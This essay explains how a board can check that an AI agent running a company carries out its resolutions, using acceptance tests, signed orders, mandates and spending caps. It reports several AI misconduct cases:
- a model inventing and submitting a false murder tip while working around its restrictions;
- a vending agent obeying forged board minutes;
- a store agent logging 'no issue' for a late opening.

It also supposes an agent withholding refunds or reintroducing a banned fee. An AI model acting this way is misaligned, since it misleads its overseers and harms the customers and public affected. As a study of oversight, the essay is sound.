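# How a board can verify that an AI agent running its company carries out its decisions

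## What it means for a board's decision to be carried out by an AI agent

A company's board of directors governs by voting to adopt resolutions, which are its formal decisions, and a chief executive makes sure the company acts on them. In a company run by an AI agent, the board still votes, but the agent takes the chief executive's place. An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, so it can send payments, change prices, write to customers and hand work to other AI agents. The board is the principal, meaning the body on whose behalf the agent acts, and the board in turn acts for the owners. The operating agent is the AI system that runs the company day to day, including its subagents, which are the AI agents that do parts of the work on its instruction.

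Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described this arrangement in a 2020 interview with the podcast host Lex Fridman. He imagined humanity as "the board members of a company where the AGI is the CEO", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly an AI system with the full range of human abilities. The people of a country or a city would vote on what their AGI should do, and the AGI "goes and does it". Fridman said that a board can always fire its chief executive. Sutskever agreed and said the board could press a reset button and re-randomize the parameters, the numbers inside a model that are set by training. He also thought it was definitely possible to build AI systems that want their humans to control them.

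In Sutskever's picture, the board votes on decisions and can press a button to reset the AI agent. A board that cannot tell whether the agent carried out its decision does not know when to press the button.

### AI-run companies in late 2026

The existing businesses closest to being run by an AI agent are small, with people closely involved. Andon Labs, a startup founded by Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund in 2023, opened a shop in San Francisco on 1 April 2026 that is run by Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude models. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), the lab gave Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and internet access, and told it to open a store and turn a profit. Luna chose the stock, posted the job advertisements and held about 20 interviews. According to *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), in the German trade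 publication etailment, just over $60,000 remained after five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI models alone had cost about as much.

Luna's independence has limits. The lab formally employs the shop's workers, and a separate program checks Luna's behaviour against its instructions and alerts the lab when Luna breaks a rule. The lab has had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law, etailment reports. The same lab runs a café in Stockholm through an agent named Mona, which has a lease, a budget and full operational authority, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

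Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, instead bought existing firms. In July 2026 it announced that it would spend up to $1 million on a small software or e-commerce business and have an AI system run it and double its revenue within six months. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, using figures supplied by the company, that its system, Steve, was running three small digital businesses by 9 November. Monthly revenue at one had grown by 127.7%, another was still 3% below its level at purchase, and the third had been on the system for only a week. In its own announcement, Skyfall AI calls Steve the world's first AI CEO, but explains in the same passage that a human owner sets the direction and makes the business-critical decisions. Its technical chief, Kaheer Suleman, was more cautious, and is quoted in Dagens PS's *Köper hela företaget* as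 saying that people should always remain responsible to some extent.

Each of these businesses is a single case, observed for weeks or months and mostly described by its owner. Simulation allows repeated trials. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has AI agents run a fictional subscription-software company, NovaMind, for 500 simulated days. An agent starts with $1 million and no customers. It has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large clients, and a database of 19 tables to query. The 26 groups of customers have hidden levels of satisfaction and willingness to pay, which the agent has to infer from sales, cancellations, complaints and posts on a simulated social network. Competitors improve and customers' tastes change. Research spending may bring in revenue weeks later, or never. The score is the cash left on the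 last day, and a balance below zero ends the run.

The Princeton team tested 16 models, with three runs each. Only three models ever finished with more money than they started with: Claude Fable 5 ended its best run with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. Even these models were erratic, and GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt at around day 190 in its other two runs. Across all models, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. A simple program with fixed prices and no language model reached $15.8 million, though the comparison somewhat favors the program because Chen and colleagues tried many settings for it and kept the best. Results also depended heavily on the software around the model. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did worse inside their own developers' standard coding tools.

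So the models of mid-2026 could operate a company's machinery, though seldom reliably well. Whether they would do what a board told them is a separate matter, on which *CEO-Bench* is silent, because NovaMind has no board and its agent has no resolutions to follow. (A different benchmark from the same month, *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), also goes by the name CEO-Bench. It tests how a model in the chief executive's role reallocates resources.)

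### The refund, and the principal–agent problem

Suppose an operating agent runs an online wholesaler. The board decides that the company should not have charged its customers a $30 fee. It resolves to refund the fee within 30 days to all 12,000 customers who paid it, $360,000 in total, and never to charge it again. The refund is a job with a deadline, while the ban on the fee is a standing rule that the agent must obey indefinitely.

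The board faces what economists call a principal–agent problem. One party acts for another, their aims may differ, the agent knows more than the principal about what it is doing, and finding out takes the principal time or money. The wholesaler's operating agent works with the payment records and the customers' messages all day, while the directors meet perhaps once a month. Spending ten minutes checking each of the 12,000 accounts would take one person 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. No board will pay for that every time it passes a resolution, so it checks some of the work and trusts the agent on the rest.

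Owners can bring a human executive's interests closer to their own by paying partly in shares, and the executive knows that a breach may lead to dismissal or a lawsuit. These measures work on someone who wants money and a career, but an AI agent draws no salary. A board can remove a bad agent by replacing it, but whether the prospect of replacement restrains the agent beforehand depends on how its developers trained it, which a board is poorly placed to judge.

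An agent can also drift from the owner's aims without being greedy. Luna, the agent at the San Francisco shop, drifted towards leniency. It had instructions to make a profit, but etailment reports that staff arrived late 27 times without receiving a single warning. Petersson counts Luna's friendliness in its favour, and notes that more ruthless models earned more in tests.

The board is better off in one respect with an AI agent than with a person, because software can record everything the agent does and engineers can test the same model on an invented case as often as they like.

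### Which checks survive when one model fills every post

Boards of ordinary companies rarely check from scratch that a decision was carried out, relying instead on how the company is organized. If a human chief executive announced that the wholesaler had paid all 12,000 refunds, the finance director would know whether the money had left and would have her own reputation to protect. Customer-service staff would hear from customers who hadn't been paid. One person prepares a payment, another approves it, and a third reconciles the bank statement. Accountants call this separation of duties, and it is meant to ensure that a fraud or a large mistake needs at least two people. An outside auditor also examines the books once a year.

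If one AI model does all of this work through subagents with the titles of finance director, payments clerk and customer service, the organization chart looks the same, but the officers have lost most of their independence. Copies of one model tend to misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. If they also share a memory and one of them records an error in it, the others treat the error as fact. Agreement among five such officers is therefore little better evidence than a report from one. Companies can restore some of the separation by using different models, or by giving subagents separate permissions that none of them can change, but a second model does not replace a person who has a conscience and a career at stake. It is also unsettled how much separate AI officers would improve a chief executive's decisions. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* leaves a version in which each adviser is a separate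 model instance to future work.

A company with no employees has no staff to notice problems and object, and this loss is easy to underrate. Amazon tested a system that moved warehouse workers between tasks every three minutes. Several warehouse managers asked technicians to switch it off because it took no account of what individual workers could do, according to internal messages that Dagens PS describes. Amazon replied that the complaints came from a few managers early in the test and do not reflect how the system works today. Even on Amazon's account, people inside the operation noticed a problem and complained without anyone having designed a check for it.

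The checks that remain come from outside the company. The bank has its own record of each payment, customers know whether they received $30, and the auditor still comes. But an auditor who works only from documents the operating agent prepared loses much of the advantage of being an outsider.

### Five links between the vote and its effect

For the board's decision to take effect, and for the board to know that it has, five things must hold:

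1. The agent receives the genuine decision.
2. It understands the decision as the board meant it.
3. It acts on the decision.
4. It reports truthfully on what it did.
5. It keeps to the decision later.

Truthful reporting differs from the other four links because customers can get their money back even if the report is wrong, but the board would not know whether they had. The risks of failure at each link also compound. If, for illustration, each link holds 95% of the time when the ones before it have held, all five hold only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77).

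Receiving the correct decision is harder for an AI agent than for a human chief executive, who usually sits in the boardroom during the vote. The agent receives the decision as text, and a forged message that raises the refund to $300, or an early draft with the wrong list of customers, may reach it through the same channel as the real resolution and look just as official.

An agent can misunderstand an instruction even when every word is clear. It may not be obvious whether "customers" includes those who have since closed their accounts, or whether a credit towards the next order counts as a refund. The Stockholm café may be a real case of an agent taking an aim too literally. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese news report that relies on one of the café's two baristas, says that Mona found in the summer that some pastries went unsold and were thrown away, so it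 stopped ordering pastries and all other fresh food. Waste fell, but by November the only thing left to eat was a chocolate ball in plastic wrapping, and lunchtime customers were walking out. The story is second-hand and should carry little weight as evidence about Mona, but it illustrates how an agent can pursue a quantity it can count and neglect the purpose behind it.

A simpler failure to act occurred at one of Skyfall's businesses. During a routine website update, a growth agent assigned the deployment to an engineering agent, which sent it straight back, and the two kept passing the task between them. Stanciuc reports that neither took responsibility for it and that one lacked the access to make the change. Each subagent could have shown that it had responded promptly to every task it received, but the website stayed unchanged until Steve changed its own rules so that a coordinating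 agent settles such disputes.

A report can mislead a board without an elaborate lie. In July an employee of the San Francisco shop told Luna to expect a half-hour delay, then went silent and opened the store 91 minutes late. Luna logged "no issue", according to News Anyway. A director who read only the log would have concluded that the shop had opened normally. The wholesaler's board would be misled in the same way if its agent sent 12,000 payment requests and reported 12,000 refunds without checking how many the bank returned.

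Current agents struggle to keep to a decision because much of what they know sits in a limited working memory, the context, which the software around them periodically clears or compresses. *CEO-Bench* wiped an agent's history at the start of every simulated week, about seventy times over 500 days, and left it only its standing instructions and a memory file that the agent could edit. The agent would keep following a ban on a fee only if it had written the ban into the file, never deleted it, and took account of it each week.

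Luna had the same problem in a real shop. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissing the worker only after the lab told it to search its memory for existing policies. Human staff then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

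The agent may also change after the vote. According to Kenh14, Andon Labs moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model. Steve is designed to rewrite parts of its own code and instructions, and Skyfall AI states that the owner's rules also govern those rewrites. By next spring, the system setting the wholesaler's prices may no longer be the one that received the board's resolution, and it may have reintroduced the fee under another name.

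### Inability, misunderstanding and disobedience

Suppose that on day 30 the bank statement shows 9,000 refunds, and 3,000 customers are still owed a total of $90,000. The statement would look the same whether the agent was unable to carry out the decision, misunderstood it or disobeyed it. The agent was unable if it tried to pay these customers but their cards had expired and it had no authority to send money any other way. It misunderstood if it took "customers" to mean current customers, left out 3,000 closed accounts and believed the job was complete. It disobeyed only if it read the resolution correctly, had the means to pay, and held the money back to protect the company's cash balance.

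Each cause needs a different remedy. The board can fix a lack of access by granting it and a misreading by clarifying the resolution, but giving wider payment powers to an agent that deliberately withheld money would make matters worse. The board therefore has to work out which cause applies, and it can't rely on the agent's explanation, because an agent that disobeyed could also claim that its card had expired. A better test is to change one condition and see what the agent does. If the board supplies a second payment route and the agent pays the same day, the agent was probably unable to pay before. If it pays as soon as the board specifies that closed accounts count, it probably misunderstood the resolution. Neither result is conclusive, because an agent that had deliberately withheld the money might also pay once it realized it was being watched.

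The published cases from real businesses mostly point to the milder explanations. Skyfall's two subagents lacked access or a rule about who decides, and Mona, if the barista's story is right, misjudged a goal. Luna is harder to classify. Forgetting a policy is a kind of inability, but the "no issue" entry might equally reflect a lenient reading of the rules or a trained habit of being agreeable. Andon Labs has since replayed the dismissal scenario with seven leading models. Such a replay can show whether a lapse is specific to one model or common to many, which a board cannot learn from watching its own agent once.

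## Writing and signing a decision so that its execution can be checked

When it voted on the refund, the wholesaler's board could have ruled out one misreading by writing that closed accounts were included. A board makes a resolution checkable by attaching acceptance tests, which are checks, fixed before the work begins, that show whether the agent has carried out the resolution.

### From a vague resolution to acceptance tests

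Suppose the board's first draft reads, "The company will promptly refund customers who paid the $30 fee and will stop charging it." A human chief executive who had sat through the discussion would probably know what to do, but an operating agent could comply with every word and leave the customers no better off. It could add a $30 credit to each account, valid for two weeks on orders above $500, and record 12,000 refunds although no money had left the company. Or it could return $30 in cash to everyone, delete the fee from the price list and add a $30 "order processing charge" to the next invoice, so that customers hand the refund back with their next purchase. An agent also instructed to protect the cash balance might, without malice, arrive at either scheme as a reasonable compromise.

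Engineers who check the work of AI agents face the same difficulty with ordinary computer tasks. *VeriCUA* (2026), a paper on verifying agents that operate computers, has a language model break each task into single conditions that a checker can confirm one at a time. The model must describe the final state and not the steps, treat "all" as meaning all, keep names and values exact, split compound requests, and mark which conditions are essential and which are cosmetic. Applied to the refund, with a vote on 1 December 2026, the method gives something like this:

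| Element | The board's wording | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|
| Who | All 12,000 customers on the attached list, including those with closed accounts | Each customer number on the list matches exactly one refund |
| Amount | $30 each, in money, not credit or vouchers | Each refund is for $30, and the total is $360,000 |
| Deadline | 31 December 2026 | The bank shows each payment as settled by that date |
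| Means | Refund the original card; if that fails, pay a bank account the customer confirms; if that fails, post a check. Add no new charge. | No refund took another route, and no invoice has a type of charge missing from the approved list |
| Evidence | The bank's own record, which the board's auditor obtains directly | The auditor matches the record to the customer list |
| Doubt | Hold the payment in question, continue with the others, and ask the board within two working days | Each held payment has a dated question and a dated answer |
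| Lapse | Authority to pay refunds ends on 15 January 2027; the ban on the fee lasts until the board repeals it | No refund follows that date without a new order, and invoices pass the charge test every month |

The tests have to apply to each customer because totals can hide errors. An agent that paid $60 to 6,000 customers and nothing to the other 6,000 would also have spent $360,000. The order stays open while any payment is held, since an agent could otherwise call 3,000 awkward cases doubtful and report success on the rest. After the lapse date, the agent may no longer make payments, but the company still owes money to any customer who was missed, and the board has to decide what happens next.

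Software developers have a standard form for such tests, called Given-When-Then, which *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) illustrates with a refund. Given a payment that the company has received, when someone requests a refund no larger than the payment, then the system executes the refund exactly once, however often the request arrives. Each request carries an idempotency key, a unique label that stays the same on every retry. To test the rule, a program sends the same request twice and checks that the ledger has a single entry for it. The wholesaler needs this protection because its agent may lose its working memory partway through the job and start again at the top of the list, and paying 9,000 customers a second time would cost $270,000.

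The row on means departs from *VeriCUA*, under whose rules the model ignores how a task was done if the end state is right. That suits a task such as setting a phone's brightness, but a board cares how its agent pays for a refund, and the means are harder to test than the result. Checking "Do not raise prices to recover the cost" would require knowing why the agent had raised a price. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* calls a constraint that no tool can enforce "a wish rather than a constraint". The board's substitute, a ban on new types of charge, can be checked from the invoices, although it would miss a small increase in every price. A 90-day freeze on all prices would rule out such an increase, but it would also block increases that suppliers' costs justified.

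To be testable, a decision has to use terms that appear in the company's records. *VIGIL* (2026), a system for checking agents' behavior against written rules, automatically extracts from a run the actions the agent took and the names and values involved, then restates the rules in those terms and tests each one. For the wholesaler, "no fee under another name" becomes a statement about line types on invoices. Checking the agent's actions can still miss something it failed to do. A customer who never received a refund may not appear in the payment log, so the refund test has to start from the list of customers.

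Some conditions can't be translated this way, such as the requirement that the letter to customers not discourage them from cashing the check. A language model can judge these, and *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) presents one that judges many at once. It labels each criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable. The third label matters to a board because the rule for posting checks doesn't apply if every card refund succeeds, and counting it as satisfied would make the agent's record look better than it was. The model compared 1,000 criteria with a text of about 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) in under two seconds on one high-end chip, so a board doesn't need to keep a resolution short to save computing time.

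### Why a list of prohibitions is not enough

On 18 July 2026, during an automated test by Anthropic, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. In the test, the model made up sample tasks for randomly chosen web pages, including this one, and then performed them. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, claiming to recall a person near the scene who matched the description. PhillyVoice reports that the page described no suspect, and the model had invented the sighting.

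The instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or "submit anything destructive", but "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's account, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached detectives. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and notified the police on 7 October, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). (PhillyVoice dates the notice to 8 October, when the two sides met.) Anthropic disclosed the case publicly on 9 October in its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The police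 called the delay unacceptable.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues in PhillyVoice that the model treated a list of forbidden actions as the full boundary of acceptable behavior. She writes that a human worker with the same list would still know not to send the police a made-up eyewitness account. Her reading of the model's reasoning is an inference, but it fits what happened. The list also included a catch-all ban on destructive actions, which works only if the agent has the judgment that the rest of the list was meant to replace. Many people would say that false evidence in a murder case is destructive, but the model evidently did not apply the word that way.

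Lengthening the list also creates problems. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* notes that the standing instructions for Claude 4 were already as long as a book chapter, and questions whether anyone can find all the conflicts in a document that long. A model told to respect privacy and not to assist a crime may be unable to do both. The article concludes that nobody can write reasonable rules for every situation, and notes that legislators have the same problem.

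Lior recommends telling agents what they may do as well as what they may not. The board's rule on means does this by allowing only three payment routes. If the board only listed prohibitions, an agent with 400 expired cards might buy customers' current bank details from a data broker because no director had thought to forbid it. A list of permissions will also be incomplete, and the agent will eventually stop at something harmless that the board forgot to allow. The resulting question and late refund are less serious than an act the board failed to prohibit, which might go unnoticed for ten weeks.

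Permissions help only if the agent stops when a task requires something they don't allow. Anthropic attributes most of the behavior in its October report to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction that keeps it from completing a task as given. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) describes another of the incidents, in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before that step. A better list of permissions would not have prevented that. The board's instruction for cases of doubt allows the agent to leave a payment unfinished, which removes one reason for a workaround but does not guarantee that the agent will stop.

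### A mistaken election and forged minutes

A clearly worded order is little use if the agent also obeys orders that the board never gave. Two failures of this kind occurred in Project Vend, an experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs. In 2025 they put an AI agent named Claudius, a version of Claude, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. Claudius researched products, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat program. People stocked the shelves and made the purchases. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company switched to newer models, added tools for tracking customers and stock, opened shops in New York and London, and gave Claudius an AI supervisor named Seymour Cash. The customers were Anthropic's staff, and many enjoyed trying to trick the agent.

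The first failure came when the staff voted on a name for the supervisor. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organization had voted for that name, and Claudius accepted the claim. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. The project's overseers had to step in and restore Seymour Cash. Claudius had made two separate mistakes. It accepted an unproven count, and it treated a vote on the supervisor's name as a vote on who would be chief executive.

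The second took place at the Wall Street Journal, where Anthropic had installed a vending operation for reporters to test. The newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) tells how Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, posted fake minutes of a board meeting. The minutes named colleagues as directors and said the board had suspended the AI supervisor's authority to approve decisions and halted all for-profit sales. Claudius told Seymour Cash that the minutes appeared to be fabricated. Seymour Cash replied that Long must get one of four named colleagues to confirm the meeting on record, and that Claudius should accept no directives without that confirmation. After the two agents discussed it further, Seymour Cash accepted the takeover and everything in the machine became free.

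Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have gone wrong because its context had filled up with old messages. Anthropic also said that this version of the model had fewer safeguards than the models it sells. A newer model in a better-organized system might resist longer, and this is only one case, in which journalists were trying their best to break the system. Still, the agents recognized the forgery and chose a sound remedy, then gave in before anyone supplied the confirmation, so whether an order is treated as genuine should not depend on whether someone can persuade a language model.

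### How signatures show that an order is genuine

Ordinary software can check a digital signature on an order. Each director has two mathematically linked keys, a private key that never leaves the director's device and a public key that anyone may see. The device computes a signature from the private key and the text of the order. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact text. The check fails if a single character changes, and nobody has a practical way to compute a valid signature without the private key.

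A resolution is an act of the board, but one signature proves only that one director agreed. The wholesaler has five directors, so it could require signatures from any three on each order. If a thief has a 5% chance of obtaining any one director's key in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of obtaining at least three is about 0.12% (10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵). The board can also still sign orders if two directors lose their phones. But the calculation no longer holds if the keys are on laptops that the operating agent maintains, because one intrusion, or the agent itself, could then reach all the keys.

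The checking program also needs a register of who sits on the board, with each director's public key and dates of office. Long's minutes succeeded partly because no such register existed, so she could appoint the directors in the same document that recorded their vote. The operating agent must not be able to edit the register. The company's lawyer or another outsider could keep it, changing it only after a valid election or resignation.

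Old orders are a subtler danger. The board must once have approved the $30 fee, and that order, say number 31, still carries three valid signatures, so anyone who sent it to the agent again could bring back the fee. A sequence number inside the signed text prevents this, because the checking program accepts each number only once and in order. If order 49 arrives when the last accepted order was 47, the program also detects that order 48 is missing.

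The refund order might then look like this:

- **Number:** 48, replacing order 31
- **Adopted:** 1 December 2026
- **Purpose:** to leave every customer who paid the fee as well off as if the company had never charged it
- **Terms:** the seven elements and their acceptance tests
- **Attachment:** the list of 12,000 customers, identified by its fingerprint (a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file does)
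- **Signatures:** directors Adeyemi, Brandt and Castillo

Before the agent acts on the order, a program outside its control checks it:

1. It looks up the three directors in the register and confirms that they are different people who held office on 1 December.
2. It tests each signature against the full text and that director's public key.
3. It confirms that the last order it accepted was number 47.
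4. It computes the fingerprint of the customer list and compares it with the one in the order.
5. It records order 48 as accepted and passes it to the agent.

If someone changes the refund to $300, all three signatures fail. An early draft of the customer list has a fingerprint that doesn't match. If Castillo had left the board in November, only two signatures would count, and Adeyemi could not supply the missing one by signing twice. Without a signed order, a message that the board has voted gives the agent no new authority, whoever sends it.

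A valid signature shows that someone with access to the key signed the text, but not that the director read or understood it. If the operating agent controls the screen on which directors read resolutions, it could display one text and submit another for signature, so the signing device must itself display the text being signed. Checking the signatures authenticates the order but doesn't make the agent obey it. Software could execute some decisions directly from the vote, but refunding customers whose cards have expired or whose accounts are closed still requires an agent.

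### Asking the agent to restate the order

A signature would have exposed the unproven vote count in Anthropic's office, but it would not have stopped Claudius from confusing the supervisor's name with the supervisor's job. A simple precaution against such misreadings is to have the agent explain what it plans to do before acting. If Claudius had first written to its overseers that it was about to announce Mihir as chief executive, they could have quickly corrected it.

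The restatement should say specifically what the agent will do, because a model's paraphrase of an ambiguous sentence can be just as ambiguous. The wholesaler's board could ask how many customers the agent will pay, how much it will pay in total, and how it will handle a customer who closed an account in June and whose card has expired. If the agent answers 9,000 customers and $270,000, the board has found the misreading before the first payment. The signed order remains the authority, so an unnoticed error in the restatement does not change what the agent must do.

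But a correct restatement is weak evidence of what the agent will do later. Seymour Cash stated the right rule about board confirmation and then abandoned it. An earlier version of Claudius at the Journal wrote that it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions", and later approved the purchase of one. An agent that meant to disobey could also restate an order correctly. Restatement therefore catches initial misunderstandings but does little about forgetting, pressure or disobedience.

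### Exact orders and the agent's judgment

A board that specifies everything may lose the benefit of having a capable agent. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for AI agents, advises stating the goal briefly and leaving the method open, because every added word can introduce an ambiguity or a detail that the tests miss. It also warns that a page of precise requirements can be "perfectly well specified and still wrong". If the wholesaler's bank blocked a batch of card refunds on 30 December, an agent that followed the order literally would work through the failed cards one by one instead of telephoning the bank, as a sensible manager would.

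Project Vend offers some contrary evidence, since Anthropic counts making Claudius follow procedures among its most effective changes. The agent had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools, where before it had immediately quoted a low price and a quick delivery. This led to higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic promises. Anthropic changed the models and tools in the same phase, so nobody can say how much of the shop's improvement came from the procedures.

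The two positions are largely compatible, since a board can state both a purpose and limits. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests stating the goal in ordinary language and the safety constraints in formal terms, because ordinary language is ambiguous and formal rules are hard to write for open-ended tasks. Order 48 lets the agent decide the sequence of payments, the wording of the letters and when to call the bank. Its statement of purpose helps with cases the directors did not foresee. For example, if a customer paid the fee twice, the agent should tell the board. If the barista's account is right, the café agent Mona might have kept ordering pastries had its instructions explained that reducing waste was meant to help a café that still served food.

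An agent could also use the purpose of an order to excuse breaking its limits. It could reason that store credit keeps the company solvent, that a solvent company serves its customers, and that credit therefore fulfills the purpose better than cash. The order must therefore state that the agent may use the purpose to choose among permitted actions, but never to add new ones. When the purpose and a limit conflict, the agent must keep to the limit until the board answers. The company loses out when the agent's idea was a good one, and loses more the longer directors take to reply.

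The refund is also an easy case because the board knows what the finished job looks like. If the board instead resolved to "win back the trust of customers who paid the fee", it could set a budget and forbid certain methods, but no test fixed in advance would show that the agent had succeeded. The board could measure repeat orders and complaints, but an agent could improve both with discounts that the company can't afford. For such a resolution, the board would do better to authorize three months of work and a fixed sum, then look at the results and vote again.

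## Limiting what the agent can do without the board's authority

Order 48 forbids the wholesaler's operating agent from adding new charges or paying refunds by an unapproved route, but the agent could still do either if its tools allow it. A preventive control blocks an unauthorized act when the agent attempts it, as when a bank refuses to pay someone who is not on an approved list. A detective control, such as an audit, finds the act afterwards.

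If a limit prevents the agent from doing something, the board doesn't have to check whether the agent did it. Normally the board can't tell from the total spent whether every customer received $30. But suppose the bank holds the $360,000 for refunds in a separate account and pays only the 12,000 listed customers. It refuses any amount other than $30, and any second payment to the same customer unless the first has come back. The account can then reach zero only if the bank has paid every customer, and the board can confirm this from the balance alone. Someone still has to test the limits, but they only need to attempt a payment of $31, a payment to someone not on the list and a repeat payment, and confirm that the bank rejects all three.

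Preventing an agent's harmful actions matters most when the board can't undo the damage. *From systems of record to systems of trust*, an opinion article by Sharma published by the World Economic Forum, compares auditing an autonomous agent to analyzing a bullet's path after it has hit the wall. The comparison fits a payment to a fraudster, which the company may never recover. It fits a wrong price less well, because the company can correct the price the next morning and repay whoever was overcharged.

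### Permissions, caps and second signatures

An agent acts through its tools, so the most direct limit is on what each tool accepts. A general payment tool accepts any payee and any amount, but a refund tool could accept only a customer number, look up the card and pay a fixed $30. The invoicing program could reject any type of charge that is not on the approved list, so the agent could not bring the fee back under another name. These limits fail if the agent can get the same result another way, such as with a password to the payment system, or if it can edit the tool. Editing is a real possibility with an agent like Skyfall AI's Steve, which rewrites parts of its own code.

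Someone also has to write down what the agent may do. In *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, Duet recommends a single record of the agent's permitted actions, the conditions on them and the people who oversee it. The record treats agents that work together as one system, which is important for spending caps because twenty subagents capped at $5,000 each can spend $100,000 between them. Duet's example of unclear authority is Mona, the café agent in Stockholm, which ordered large quantities of supplies that didn't match its menu. A spending cap would have limited the cost of that mistake but would not have prevented it.

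A cap also limits losses. If the agent can spend up to $20,000 a day and the company checks its payments once a week, the agent can misspend at most $140,000 before anyone looks. If nobody looks until the board's monthly meeting, it can misspend $600,000. The board can reduce this amount by lowering the cap or by shortening the detection lag, the time between a wrong action and its discovery.

For larger payments, the bank can require a second signature from a person. A second signature from another AI agent offers much less protection. In the Wall Street Journal's vending experiment, the AI supervisor demanded proof of a fake board decision but then accepted the decision without any proof.

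Most of these limits are best set outside the company, at a bank or a custodian (a firm that holds assets for others). The bank's rule stays the same even if the agent loses a cap written in its instructions when its memory is cleared, or a replacement model interprets those instructions differently. Card networks have begun to sell such limits for AI agents. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*, a Mastercard product introduced in June 2026 lets a business give its agent a credential and set which purchases it may make and how much it may spend. Mastercard describes these limits as "programmatically enforced". In a pilot in Singapore, an agent used the product to buy digital services within the limits its business had set. The pilot would have been stronger evidence if the agent had tried to exceed those limits and failed.

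### Signed payment mandates

A mandate is a signed statement of what an agent may buy, which the seller and the payment firms check before any money moves. The best-documented version is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025. In AP2, a checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and from whom, and a payment mandate covers how much it may pay, when and with which card. Each can be open, which sets limits for a purchase not yet chosen, or closed, which authorizes one exact purchase.

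Suppose a director wants the wholesaler's agent to buy packaging from either of two suppliers for up to $5,000. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the steps when no human will be present at the purchase:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate containing the director's limits.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software and not by a language model, shows the director the limits. She confirms her identity, for instance with a fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates. They name the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
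3. The agent fills a cart at one of the suppliers, and the supplier signs the list of goods and prices.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that exact cart. Each contains the cart's fingerprint, so nobody can attach the payment to different goods.
5. The firm that holds the card details compares the payment mandates with the director's limits and issues a payment token.
6. The supplier compares the cart with the limits and submits the token. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart, and both return signed receipts.

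If the director is present, she approves the finished cart herself and the open mandates are unnecessary. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker, so it requires ordinary code to do the checking whether or not she is present.

In a dispute, these documents are good evidence that the director's key approved certain limits, that this agent chose this cart, that the supplier offered it at this price and that the purchase fell within the limits. They don't show whether the boxes arrived, whether the company needed them, whether the other supplier was cheaper or whether the limits expressed what the director wanted. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond the Mandate* that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent, because someone may have manipulated the information the agent used to prepare it.

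A transaction can also go wrong even when each step is valid. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) modeled AP2 and three other protocols in Tamarin, a program that searches the possible orders of messages for one that breaks a stated rule. They checked, for example, whether one credential could cause several payments, and whether a seller could deliver a service that nobody had paid for. Their 86 cases included 40 inconsistencies that no one had documented before. Most of the evidence comes from these models, but the team confirmed ten representative findings with working code or executable traces. A board that relies on mandates still has to compare the finished transaction with its original decision.

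Mandates remain at an early stage. Google contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body for sign-in standards, which is using it and a related Mastercard framework as the starting point for its own payment specifications. When Aviv and colleagues tested AP2, they found no complete public deployment, so they built their own. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for payment cards, is developing a way for the firms in a card payment to look up what a consumer authorized, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). American Express published a similar framework in October, but it had no live integrations. The company also plans to protect customers against agents' errors, but ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) notes that claims may fail where the instruction was subjective,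 such as "best" or "really nice". A resolution to "win back the trust of customers" would be just as hard to enforce through a mandate.

### The cost of human approval

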